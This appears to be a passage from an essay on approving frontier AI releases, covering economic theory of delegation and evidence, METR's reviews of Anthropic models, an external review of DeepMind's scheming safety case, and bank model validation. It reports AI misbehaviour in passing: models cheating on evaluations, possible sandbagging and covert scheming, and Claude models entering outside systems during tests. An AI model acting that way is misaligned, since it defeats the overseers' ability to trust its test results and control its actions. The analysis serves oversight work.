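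Suppose the decision instead belongs to an approver who wants what is best for society but can't measure the risk. Without a report, she would block everything, because the average model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The builder recommends releasing both the 1% and the 10% models. She can't tell them apart, but releasing both is slightly better for society than blocking both, so she follows the recommendation. Expected social value is again 0.01. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority but the builder keeps real authority.

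If the approver can discover the true figure 60% of the time and follows the builder's recommendation otherwise, the value rises to 0.241. If she always discovers it, the value is 0.395.

Raising the social cost of an unsafe release to 25 changes the second result. The models the builder recommends now have a negative value on average, so an approver who can't measure the risk blocks them all. Her payoff is 0, compared with −0.19 if the builder decides.

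| Who decides | Social cost of 20 | Social cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| An approver who relies on the builder's word | 0.01 | 0 |
| An approver who discovers the risk 60% of the time | 0.241 | 0.222 |
| An approver who always discovers the risk | 0.395 | 0.370 |

In both columns, an uninformed approver does at least as well as the builder, but most of the gain comes from knowledge. The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, and the social cost in the first column is close to 20.25, above which the approver blocks everything. At a social cost of 15, she would get 0.21 by relying on the builder and 0.42 with full knowledge.

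Garfagnini and colleagues analysed a similar yes-or-no decision in which the expert has a noisy signal of the truth. They also found that if the expert's bias is small, relying on the expert's advice is equivalent to letting the expert decide. If the bias is large and the decision-maker would reject the project without advice, she ignores the expert and rejects it. They attribute the difference from Dessein's result to the number of options. A decision-maker who can choose any point on a scale corrects for the expert's bias on average but loses detail. The lost detail matters less when she has only two options, because she can't make fine adjustments.

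Which result applies to an AI company depends on what the approver can choose. A yes-or-no decision on whether to launch is like the invented example. But Anthropic also decided which users would get Mythos 5 and which requests Fable 5 would pass to an older model. These decisions are closer to choosing a point on a scale, and an approver who lacks the builder's detailed knowledge will probably make them less well than a mildly biased builder would.

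Knowing the risk isn't enough by itself either. Suppose an approver inside the company always knows the true risk but feels only 8 of the 20 that society loses from an unsafe release. She would still release the 10% models, for an expected social value of 0.01. Anyone who knows the risk and feels more than 9 would block them and get the full 0.395, so the approver doesn't have to be perfectly impartial. Dessein likewise found cases in which the best choice is to delegate to an intermediary. At an AI company, this could be a safety officer who has access to everything the builder knows but much less to gain from a launch. The builder would also make the right decision if liability or some other penalty raised what it felt from 5 to just over 9.

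Garfagnini and colleagues also compared ways of combining the two parties' knowledge when the decision-maker has some information of her own. She does better if the expert advises and she decides than if both must vote yes. When both must agree, the expert can be less cautious about voting yes, because the project still needs her vote. The theory is fairly simple, but it gives a reason to doubt requiring both a chief executive and a safety officer to approve a launch. It might be better for one to advise and the other to decide.

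### Evidence that can be checked

So far the approver has had to take the builder's word or find out the risk herself. She may not need her own expertise if the builder can show her evidence that it can't fake. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this situation, assuming that people can withhold information but can't lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that this assumption is the main difference between their theories and Crawford and Sobel's.

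Suppose the builder in the release example can get a certificate of the model's true risk that anyone can check. A builder whose model has a 1% risk will show the certificate. The approver can then infer that a builder who shows nothing has a model with a risk of 10% or 40%, which averages 19%. A builder with a 10% risk would gain nothing by staying silent, since the approver would assume the model was at least that bad. Economists call this unravelling. The builder with the safest model reveals its risk, then the builder with the next safest does so to avoid being confused with the rest, and eventually the approver can infer that a builder who stays silent has the riskiest model.

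If the approver can check a certificate and is willing to treat a missing one as a sign of higher risk, she releases only the 1% models and gets 0.395, the same as if she could always measure the risk herself. With a social cost of 25, the builder gains too, because an approver who can't trust its word blocks everything, while certificates would get the 1% models released, which is worth 0.47 to the builder. With a social cost of 20, the builder would prefer certificates not to exist, because it gets 0.61 when the approver takes its word. So a company whose approver already accepts its word has little reason to make its evidence checkable.

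Unravelling requires the approver to know that the builder has the evidence. If the builder might never have run the tests, or might be withholding the results to protect a trade secret, the approver can't be sure that silence means bad news. The builder's claims must also be precise enough to verify. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) shows what can happen when only some claims can be checked and nobody sees how the sender investigates.

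In his example, a project has a 25% chance of being good. The sender can investigate for free but can prove only that the chance is at least 50%. The sender earns 1 if the receiver's estimate reaches 40% and 3 if it reaches 80%. If the receiver could watch the investigation, the sender would choose one that sometimes raised the estimate to 80%, for an average payoff of about 0.94. But if the receiver can't watch and takes the proof to mean 80%, the sender can do a weaker investigation that produces the same proof more often. A sensible receiver therefore takes the proof to mean exactly 50%, the least it could mean. The sender then investigates just enough to reach that level and earns only 0.5 on average.

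A safety test with a pass mark could have a similar effect. If an approver can verify only that a model passed, the builder has no reason to learn anything beyond that. Escudé finds that the receiver learns most when the only provable claim is that the project is certainly good, because the sender then has to find out the whole truth. No test can prove that an AI model is safe, but the result suggests that tougher standards produce better investigations as well as stricter decisions.

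### Choosing the tests and when to stop

Checkable evidence can mislead even if every result is true, because the builder may choose which evidence to produce. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a researcher who wants an evaluator to accept a treatment. The researcher can manipulate the trial by picking subjects who are likely to benefit, putting the healthier ones in the treatment group, or reporting only some of the outcomes. An AI company could similarly choose tasks that its model is bad at, when low scores are reassuring, or publish only the reassuring scores.

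Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one safety test. If the builder runs five independent tests, the model has an 83% chance of passing at least one. An approver who sees only that pass, and doesn't know how many tests the builder ran, could check every detail of it and still learn very little. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment on a version of this problem. Participants playing the researcher manipulated their samples much as theory predicted and always benefited from being able to do so. Those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the theory's predictions.

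Even a builder who publishes every result can gain by choosing when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses a company that pays for tests, reports them all truthfully, and gains from approval whether or not its product is good. The evaluator's estimate of the product rises and falls as results arrive. If the company can apply only once, it stops testing as soon as the estimate is high enough for approval. If the early results are bad enough, it gives up.

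For an AI model with the payoffs above and a social cost of 20, an approver breaks even at a risk of 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe and that tests are free and would eventually reveal which ones. A builder who gains equally from every release stops testing a model when its estimated risk falls to 4.8%. About 94.5% of the builder's models are then released, including 45% of the unsafe ones. Averaged over all models, the benefit from safe releases is 0.9 and the harm from unsafe ones is also 0.9, so society gains nothing. If the approver required every test to be completed, the average gain would be 0.9.

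The builder in the release example bears some of the harm, so it is less reckless than this one. If testing were free, it would rather test to the end and avoid releasing unsafe models. Making builders pay for harm can therefore improve their testing as well as their decisions.

Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement with two that give the evaluator more power. She can either keep asking for more evidence or commit to a standard before testing starts. Both lead to fewer bad approvals, but companies abandon more good products because testing takes longer and may not succeed. Committing to a standard is better for both sides than open-ended demands, because the evaluator sets it somewhat lower than she would otherwise insist on, and the company is then willing to keep testing for longer.

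Early in the twentieth century, companies in the United States could bring a drug to market when they liked. Congress passed a stricter law in 1938, after about 106 people died from taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent. The FDA gradually gained the power to demand more evidence, amendments in 1962 strengthened its control, and it can now set standards before research begins. This history supports writing down, before an AI model is trained, what evidence its release will require. Anthropic has moved in the other direction, from fixed capability levels towards a general argument about risk.

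The theory also offers some support for leaving more power with builders. Henry and Ottaviani find that when tests are expensive or delay is harmful, total welfare is higher if the company decides when to apply for approval. An evaluator who doesn't pay for tests asks for too many, and she ignores what the company gains from approval. But this result depends on testing being expensive compared with what is at stake, so the argument is probably weaker when the product is a model that might help someone make a biological weapon than when it is a new headache pill.

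### When the builder doesn't know the risk

For AI companies, the release example's least realistic assumption is that the builder knows how dangerous its model is. Anthropic, for instance, had trouble judging whether Mythos 5 had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. A builder probably knows more than the approver about how it ran its tests, but it may not know how dangerous the model is.

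If the builder in the example knew only that 10% of models are unsafe, it would expect to gain 0.40 from releasing any of them, so it would release them all. Society would lose 1.10 on average. Tests that revealed the true risk would raise the builder's expected gain to 0.61, so they would be worth 0.21 to it. They would be worth 1.11 to society, more than five times as much. The builder's bias therefore affects whether it runs the tests as well as how it uses the results.

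An independent approver can improve this even if she knows very little. If she blocks any model that the builder hasn't tested properly, testing is worth 0.61 to the builder instead of 0.21. But she has to be able to tell a proper test from a token one, or the builder could skip the expense and recommend release anyway. Her own knowledge also weakens the builder's incentive to test. If she can discover the risk without the builder's help 60% of the time, testing is worth only 0.24 to the builder, which is the loss of initiative that Aghion and Tirole described.

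Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, finds that an expert who has to pay for information doesn't acquire what he would later withhold. An approver who looks only for hidden test results might therefore find nothing, because the company never ran the tests whose results it would have hidden. Deimen and Szalay (2017) find that an expert who makes the decision himself learns what is useful for his own purposes. If he has to persuade someone else, she will discount advice based on that kind of information, which can give him a reason to learn things that are equally useful to her. In that case, keeping the decision away from the expert works better than delegating to him, the reverse of Dessein's result.

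These theories also assume that the approver understands what she is told. But much of what a builder knows is specific knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense, so even an honest builder may be unable to pass it on. An approver without technical knowledge would then do worse than the tables suggest, and paying the builder to be honest wouldn't help her.

The theories also treat the builder as one person, but its staff may disagree with each other, as Challenger's engineers and managers did. If the people who ran the tests have less to gain from a launch than their managers do, an approver can believe more detailed reports from them than from the company as a whole.

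## Approving evaluations that the reviewer cannot rerun

An evaluation of a frontier model is rarely a certificate of safety that anyone can check, though in theory a builder with a safe model could provide one. The score depends on a particular version of the model, on prompts and tools that the company may keep private, and sometimes on more computing power than a reviewer has. The FDA's statisticians can repeat a drug company's analysis from the patients' records, but most reviewers of AI models get only a score and a description of how the company produced it.

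The three views of sign-off therefore differ on whether anyone can responsibly approve a result they can't reproduce. If nobody can, either approval has to stay with the builders or outsiders need the means to repeat every test. But repeating a test is only one way to check it, and it would miss some of the most serious mistakes.

### Rerunning a test, designing another and reading the logs

A reviewer who doubts a result can rerun the builder's test, run her own test, or read the logs of what the model wrote and did during the original test. These checks require different things from the builder and catch different errors.

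| Check | What the reviewer needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the builder's test | The exact model version, prompts, tools, test items and graders, the same elicitation effort, and enough computing power | Lucky runs, miscounted scores, results from a different version of the model | Faults in the design of the test |
| Run a new test | Access to the model, preferably without its safeguards, plus her own tasks, graders, computing power and skill at elicitation | Builder's tests that are too narrow or already familiar to the model, weak elicitation by the builder | Abilities her own tasks don't cover, weak elicitation of her own |
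| Read the logs | Complete transcripts, including tool use and the model's written reasoning, and a list of every run | Cheating, broken tools, wrongly graded answers, deliberate underperformance | Runs missing from the logs, reasoning the model didn't write down |

A model scored 30% on the laboratory-planning test, perhaps because it kept giving up when a tool returned an error. If the reviewer reruns the test exactly, she will get about 30% again. The rerun confirms that the builder reported the score honestly, but it also repeats the fault. A new test with working tools might reveal a much higher ability, but it wouldn't explain the gap between the two scores. Anyone who read the logs would see the tool errors directly.

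The reviewer also needs to know how closely a rerun should match the original result. If the test consists of 100 attempts, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the results of two properly conducted runs will differ by 13 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. A reviewer who hasn't worked this out beforehand could accuse a builder over a difference caused by chance.

An exact rerun needs the same test items and the same model, and both can be hard to share. Builders keep test items private because a model trained on them will score too well, and each extra reviewer makes a leak more likely. The model also keeps changing. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early". Nobody can repeat those tests on the same snapshot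 without Anthropic's help. Models with downloadable weights are easier to check because a reviewer can keep a copy. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from 2025 done without the developer's cooperation, all of them covering DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen.

Logs can help a reviewer interpret a score that she has no reason to doubt. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The same review also found many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. A checklist is an easy way to learn about things the logs don't contain, but it requires the reviewer to rely on the builder's word again.

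A search of the logs can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. To do this quickly they relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and this led them to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found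 nothing else as serious.

Rerunning those tests on a correctly configured system might have reproduced the scores without revealing anything about the break-ins. The episode also suggests that a reviewer can help before she reads anything, because preparing the evidence for her makes the builder look at it again.

### How much a clean result rules out

Builders often report that a failure never occurred in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

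If a safeguard holds in all 300 attempts to break it, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of attempts. If there were only 30 attempts and it held in all of them, that limit rises to about 10%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for a model with many users, since it would mean 10,000 failures in a million attempts.

This also limits what a reviewer can learn from a short rerun. If the true failure rate is 1%, she has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 30 attempts. Thirty attempts might be all she can run, but they do little to confirm a result the builder got from 300. A rerun this small is much better at catching a large error than at confirming a small risk.

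The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the builder tried ten kinds of attack 30 times each, and each kind either always works or never does, the reviewer learns no more from 300 clean results than from ten. If the grader misses half of all failures, 300 clean results bound the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. The logs can help the reviewer spot both problems, but clean results don't bound the failure rate for attacks that nobody tried.

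Selective reporting can do more damage than a small sample. In the earlier example, a dangerous model with a 30% chance of passing each of five tests had an 83% chance of passing at least one, and a builder could report only that pass. If the model passed by luck, rerunning that test once has a 70% chance of exposing it. If the test was too lenient, the model will pass every rerun. A complete list of results would usually reveal the problem, because a dangerous model would pass all five tests only about once in 400 times. The list takes almost no work to produce, so even a reviewer with no access to the model can reasonably insist on it, though she has to trust that it is complete.

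### Six outsiders and a published safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers tried to find out how much they could assess with little more than a published document. The document was a 2025 safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini fell short. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers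 otherwise had little contact with the company.

The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns, so that they wouldn't adopt each other's views. They then tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. They worked out for themselves how a model inside the company might cause severe harm, looked for counterexamples to the argument, and wrote three "counter-cases" against its most important steps.

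This let the reviewers find substantial problems without any private information. The safety case rested partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 by distributing a faulty update, without anyone needing stealth. They also read the sources Google DeepMind cited on situational awareness and found that these supported a weaker claim than the one in the safety case.

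Google DeepMind had made its tests public, but none of the steps the reviewers listed involved running them. A rerun would probably have changed little, because the reviewers mainly doubted whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model didn't reliably show exceptional stealth on those tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth to do harm in practice. They also could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

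The reviewers also couldn't tell from the documents they studied whether the case covered only the language model or the tools, memory and safeguards around it as well. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to use their own definition. The company may have done the hazard analysis that other safety-critical industries expect, but it didn't publish one with the case.

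After reading the safety case alongside the company's safety framework and the model's public documentation, they still couldn't tell whether anyone had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or whether it was only exploratory research. This affects how damaging their findings are, because they held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, and many of the gaps would be forgivable in a research paper. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses.

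Barrett and colleagues spent some of their four person-months reconstructing information that Google DeepMind may already have had. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the safety case over problems they found very early, and asked for the missing material before doing anything else. Their review also took three months, which is most of the time between major model releases if one estimate of roughly 110 days is right. Reviewers working this way can improve the next safety case, but they would struggle to keep up with launches unless they started before the model was finished.

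### What METR could see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's models in the autumn of 2026 ranged from a quick assessment before release to eleven weeks with internal records.

| Review | Evidence from Anthropic | METR's own tests | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (1 September) | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | A small number, with ten business days of access | Could review and edit the summary, but METR signed off on the final text |
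| Misalignment section of the Risk Report (20 October) | The internal Risk Report | None | Could veto the review or cut any part |
| Automated research section of the Risk Report (5 November) | A private version of the Risk Report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | None on unreleased models | Could cut any non-public information |

In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR couldn't set a limit from the results. A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it, so a reviewer needs harder tests as models improve. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it drew on other evidence for this, including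 a little from Anthropic.

METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on trends in earlier models to assess Mythos 5.1, with its own tests as a supplement. In its system card for the model, Anthropic then cited METR's "external testing" as consistent with its own view that its AI research was progressing in line with current trends. METR may well have been right, but a reader could easily mistake this for two independent findings, when much of METR's evidence had come from Anthropic. If some of the 212 scores were misleading, both organisations might have made the same mistake.

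A reviewer's evaluation can also be narrower than the decision the approver has to make. METR (2026) had ten business days and five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5, and said the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also didn't try to assess the model's alignment. An approver who cited this evaluation as proof that the model was below a threshold would be using it for a purpose METR didn't intend.

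The October reviewers had the least information. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Someone who has only the report can assess whether the conclusion follows from these claims and whether the reasons for each are good, but can't tell whether Anthropic examined the right transcripts or counted the results correctly. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes to it after feedback from Anthropic, but none altered their conclusions.

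Counting errors do happen. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The survey, which covered the use of the model, was part of Anthropic's evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR also objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it can fully automate that research.

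METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Since the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field of research. Separate evidence like this can justify accepting a conclusion without reproducing the builder's tests, but an approver deciding whether to launch a model has no record of public use to consult.

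In November METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the Risk Report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

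These reviews don't show that more access makes reviewers more critical. The October review was about misalignment and the November one about automated research, so they might have differed even with the same access. METR had also been quite critical in May, when it had much less access. But someone who read only the public version could not have known how the private report was worded.

Even in November, METR was studying records, not reproducing results. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the limited access and the reliance on tasks with clear answers among the assessment's main weaknesses. METR also had to decide how much weight to give to what Anthropic's staff told it. In informal polls, staff said on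 average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The first figure describes how fast staff felt they worked and the second how fast the models improved, so an approver who only asked the builders how much AI was helping could easily have come away with the wrong one.

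### From METR to its readers

METR published a good deal of its uncertainty instead of reporting only its best result. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3x or 3x than to 2x. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9x, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for that gap. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

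However, METR's conclusion also rested on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't see why most of the team settled on about two or why some didn't. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A summary is least adequate when the evidence is this ambiguous, whereas readers would have lost little if all of it had supported the same conclusion.

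METR could check many of Anthropic's claims for itself, but the redactions prevented its readers from checking METR's. They were in much the same position as METR had been in October, when it had only a company report to read. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This matters much more to a regulator, a customer or a member of the public than to the Anthropic officials who decide on a release, because those officials can see the full evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Readers of the Risk Report face a similar difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

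Some high-access reviews end differently. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since a description of how a company monitors its agents doesn't help a rival much in building a stronger model, but evidence about what is speeding up research might.

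### Public evidence and trade secrets

Cotra's article on transparency, published six weeks before METR's November assessment, gives three reasons for making the evidence public. First, it would let other scientists judge the evaluators. Second, it would bring in researchers who currently know too little to join the discussion of safety standards. Their incentives differ from those of AI companies' staff, since a catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less from faster progress. Third, it would help the companies learn from one another. Cotra argues that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from what they publish. She says published accounts often lack the detail another company would need to repeat the work on its own systems.

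Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, so investigators would do more good by producing new evidence. This usefully corrects the idea that reviewers should mainly reproduce the builder's results, since an exact rerun can only settle a question the builder thought to ask. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out. Her own team's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code, so outsiders couldn't have repeated the analysis exactly.

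Anthropic says it redacted evidence that could speed up other AI developers. This reason conflicts with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another. If they do learn from what others publish, publishing everything would spread methods that make research faster as well as those that make it safer. That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about the pace of AI progress, but withholding the evidence is also in Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of it would have helped a rival.

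On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, described the removed material as highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company called this a trade-off that it continued to assess.

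Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not making such material public, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. After reviewing the Gemini safety case, Barrett and colleagues had similarly recommended that when a company has to withhold evidence, it should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers see it under controlled conditions.

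Confidential access would meet Anthropic's stated objection, as long as nobody leaked the material. But it wouldn't let the wider scientific community judge METR, as Cotra wants. The committee would also need its own technical advisers, because METR and Anthropic's researchers had all seen the evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it.

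## What independent model validation did in banks

Large banks employed specialists to check their colleagues' models long before frontier AI models existed. A large bank can have thousands of models, which it uses to choose borrowers, price derivatives and estimate how much it could lose in a bad week. A mistake in one can affect a whole portfolio before anyone notices. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on checking models in 2000.

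Banks call this work model validation. Validators usually belong to the second of the three lines and have their own managers. Some can withhold approval themselves, while others report to a committee that decides.

### What a validator does

Suppose a bank's modellers have built a model that estimates a small business's chance of defaulting on a loan within a year. Before the bank uses it, a validator who had no part in building it receives the documentation, data and code.

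She first checks conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits its purpose. If the modellers assumed that past cash flow predicts future cash flow, she asks how well that holds for businesses that opened last year. Many machine-learning models have little theory to assess. For these, American regulators accept more practical checks, such as measuring which inputs drive the result or comparing the model with others.

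Then she examines the data, perhaps by tracing a sample of records back to the original loan files. The bank knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it turned down would have, and that gap is hard to close.

Her next job is to reproduce the model. If she rebuilds it from the written description without looking at the modellers' code, she may find mistakes in the code or steps missing from the description. She can also build a simpler model and study the borrowers for whom the two give very different estimates. A business with a 1% chance of default in one model and 6% in the other deserves a closer look, even if she doesn't yet know which model is wrong.

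She also compares forecasts with outcomes, which banks call back-testing. If the model gives each of 10,000 business borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If the defaults were independent, the total would rarely differ from 200 by more than about 28, so 260 defaults would be strong evidence that the model was too optimistic. But businesses tend to fail together in a recession, so one bad year may be due more to the economy than to a flaw in the model.

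Trading models give faster feedback. Many of them estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. At the 99% level, a bank should lose more than its VaR on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. International rules start to penalise a bank when this happens five times. Even with a correct model, a bank would reach five by chance in about 11% of years. If losses exceeded VaR three times as often as they should, the bank would still stay below five in about 13% of years. So even with a new result every day, a validator can need more than a year to catch a serious error.

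Finally, she recommends approval, rejection or approval with limits. The limits might require the bank to use the model only for loans below a certain size, add a margin to its estimates, or fix a fault by a set date. Someone then has to keep checking that the model still works and that the bank respects the limits.

### Effective challenge in 2011 and 2026

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its central principle was effective challenge. The regulators wrote that this depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives to criticise a model if they are separate from its builders, though pay and company culture matter too. Competent reviewers have the technical skill to criticise the model. Influence comes from formal authority, seniority and support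 from top managers, and a bank can ignore good criticism from reviewers who lack it.

This is close to the third view of sign-off, since the regulators did not treat independence as an end in itself. They allowed model developers to do some of the validation work, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling.

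| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge requires | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Which banks it is for | All, in proportion to their size and complexity | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
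| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| What follows from ignoring it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, keeps the main parts of validation, including conceptual soundness, back-testing and monitoring. The agencies still expect banks to validate models they buy from others. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can start early if it considers measures such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". That is a sensible warning against judging a bank by its organisation chart, but a bank could also cite it to justify moving its validators closer to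 its modellers.

The bigger change is that the guidance puts less pressure on banks. SR 11-7 was never a law, but in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it counted as a rule the Federal Reserve should have submitted to Congress. The agencies now state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) calls this a more principles-based approach.

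The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to govern these systems through their general risk management. Other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, remain covered. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves. The exclusion is awkward for anyone hoping to copy bank validation at an AI company, because the guidance omits the kind of model those companies build.

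According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". By early December they had apparently not done so, though PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order.

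Under that framework, examiners should look more at what could go wrong than at how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. More dangerous uses "may warrant" more independent validation. But the framework sets no new expectations for the banks themselves, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

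### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London staff also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. Two reports in early 2013 reconstructed what happened, one by a task force inside the bank and one by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, titled *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

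In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank above its VaR limit of $125 million for four days. The office was already working on a new VaR model that it expected to show much less risk, and it now wanted the model quickly. The person building it had never developed a VaR model before and reported to the trader who had asked for it.

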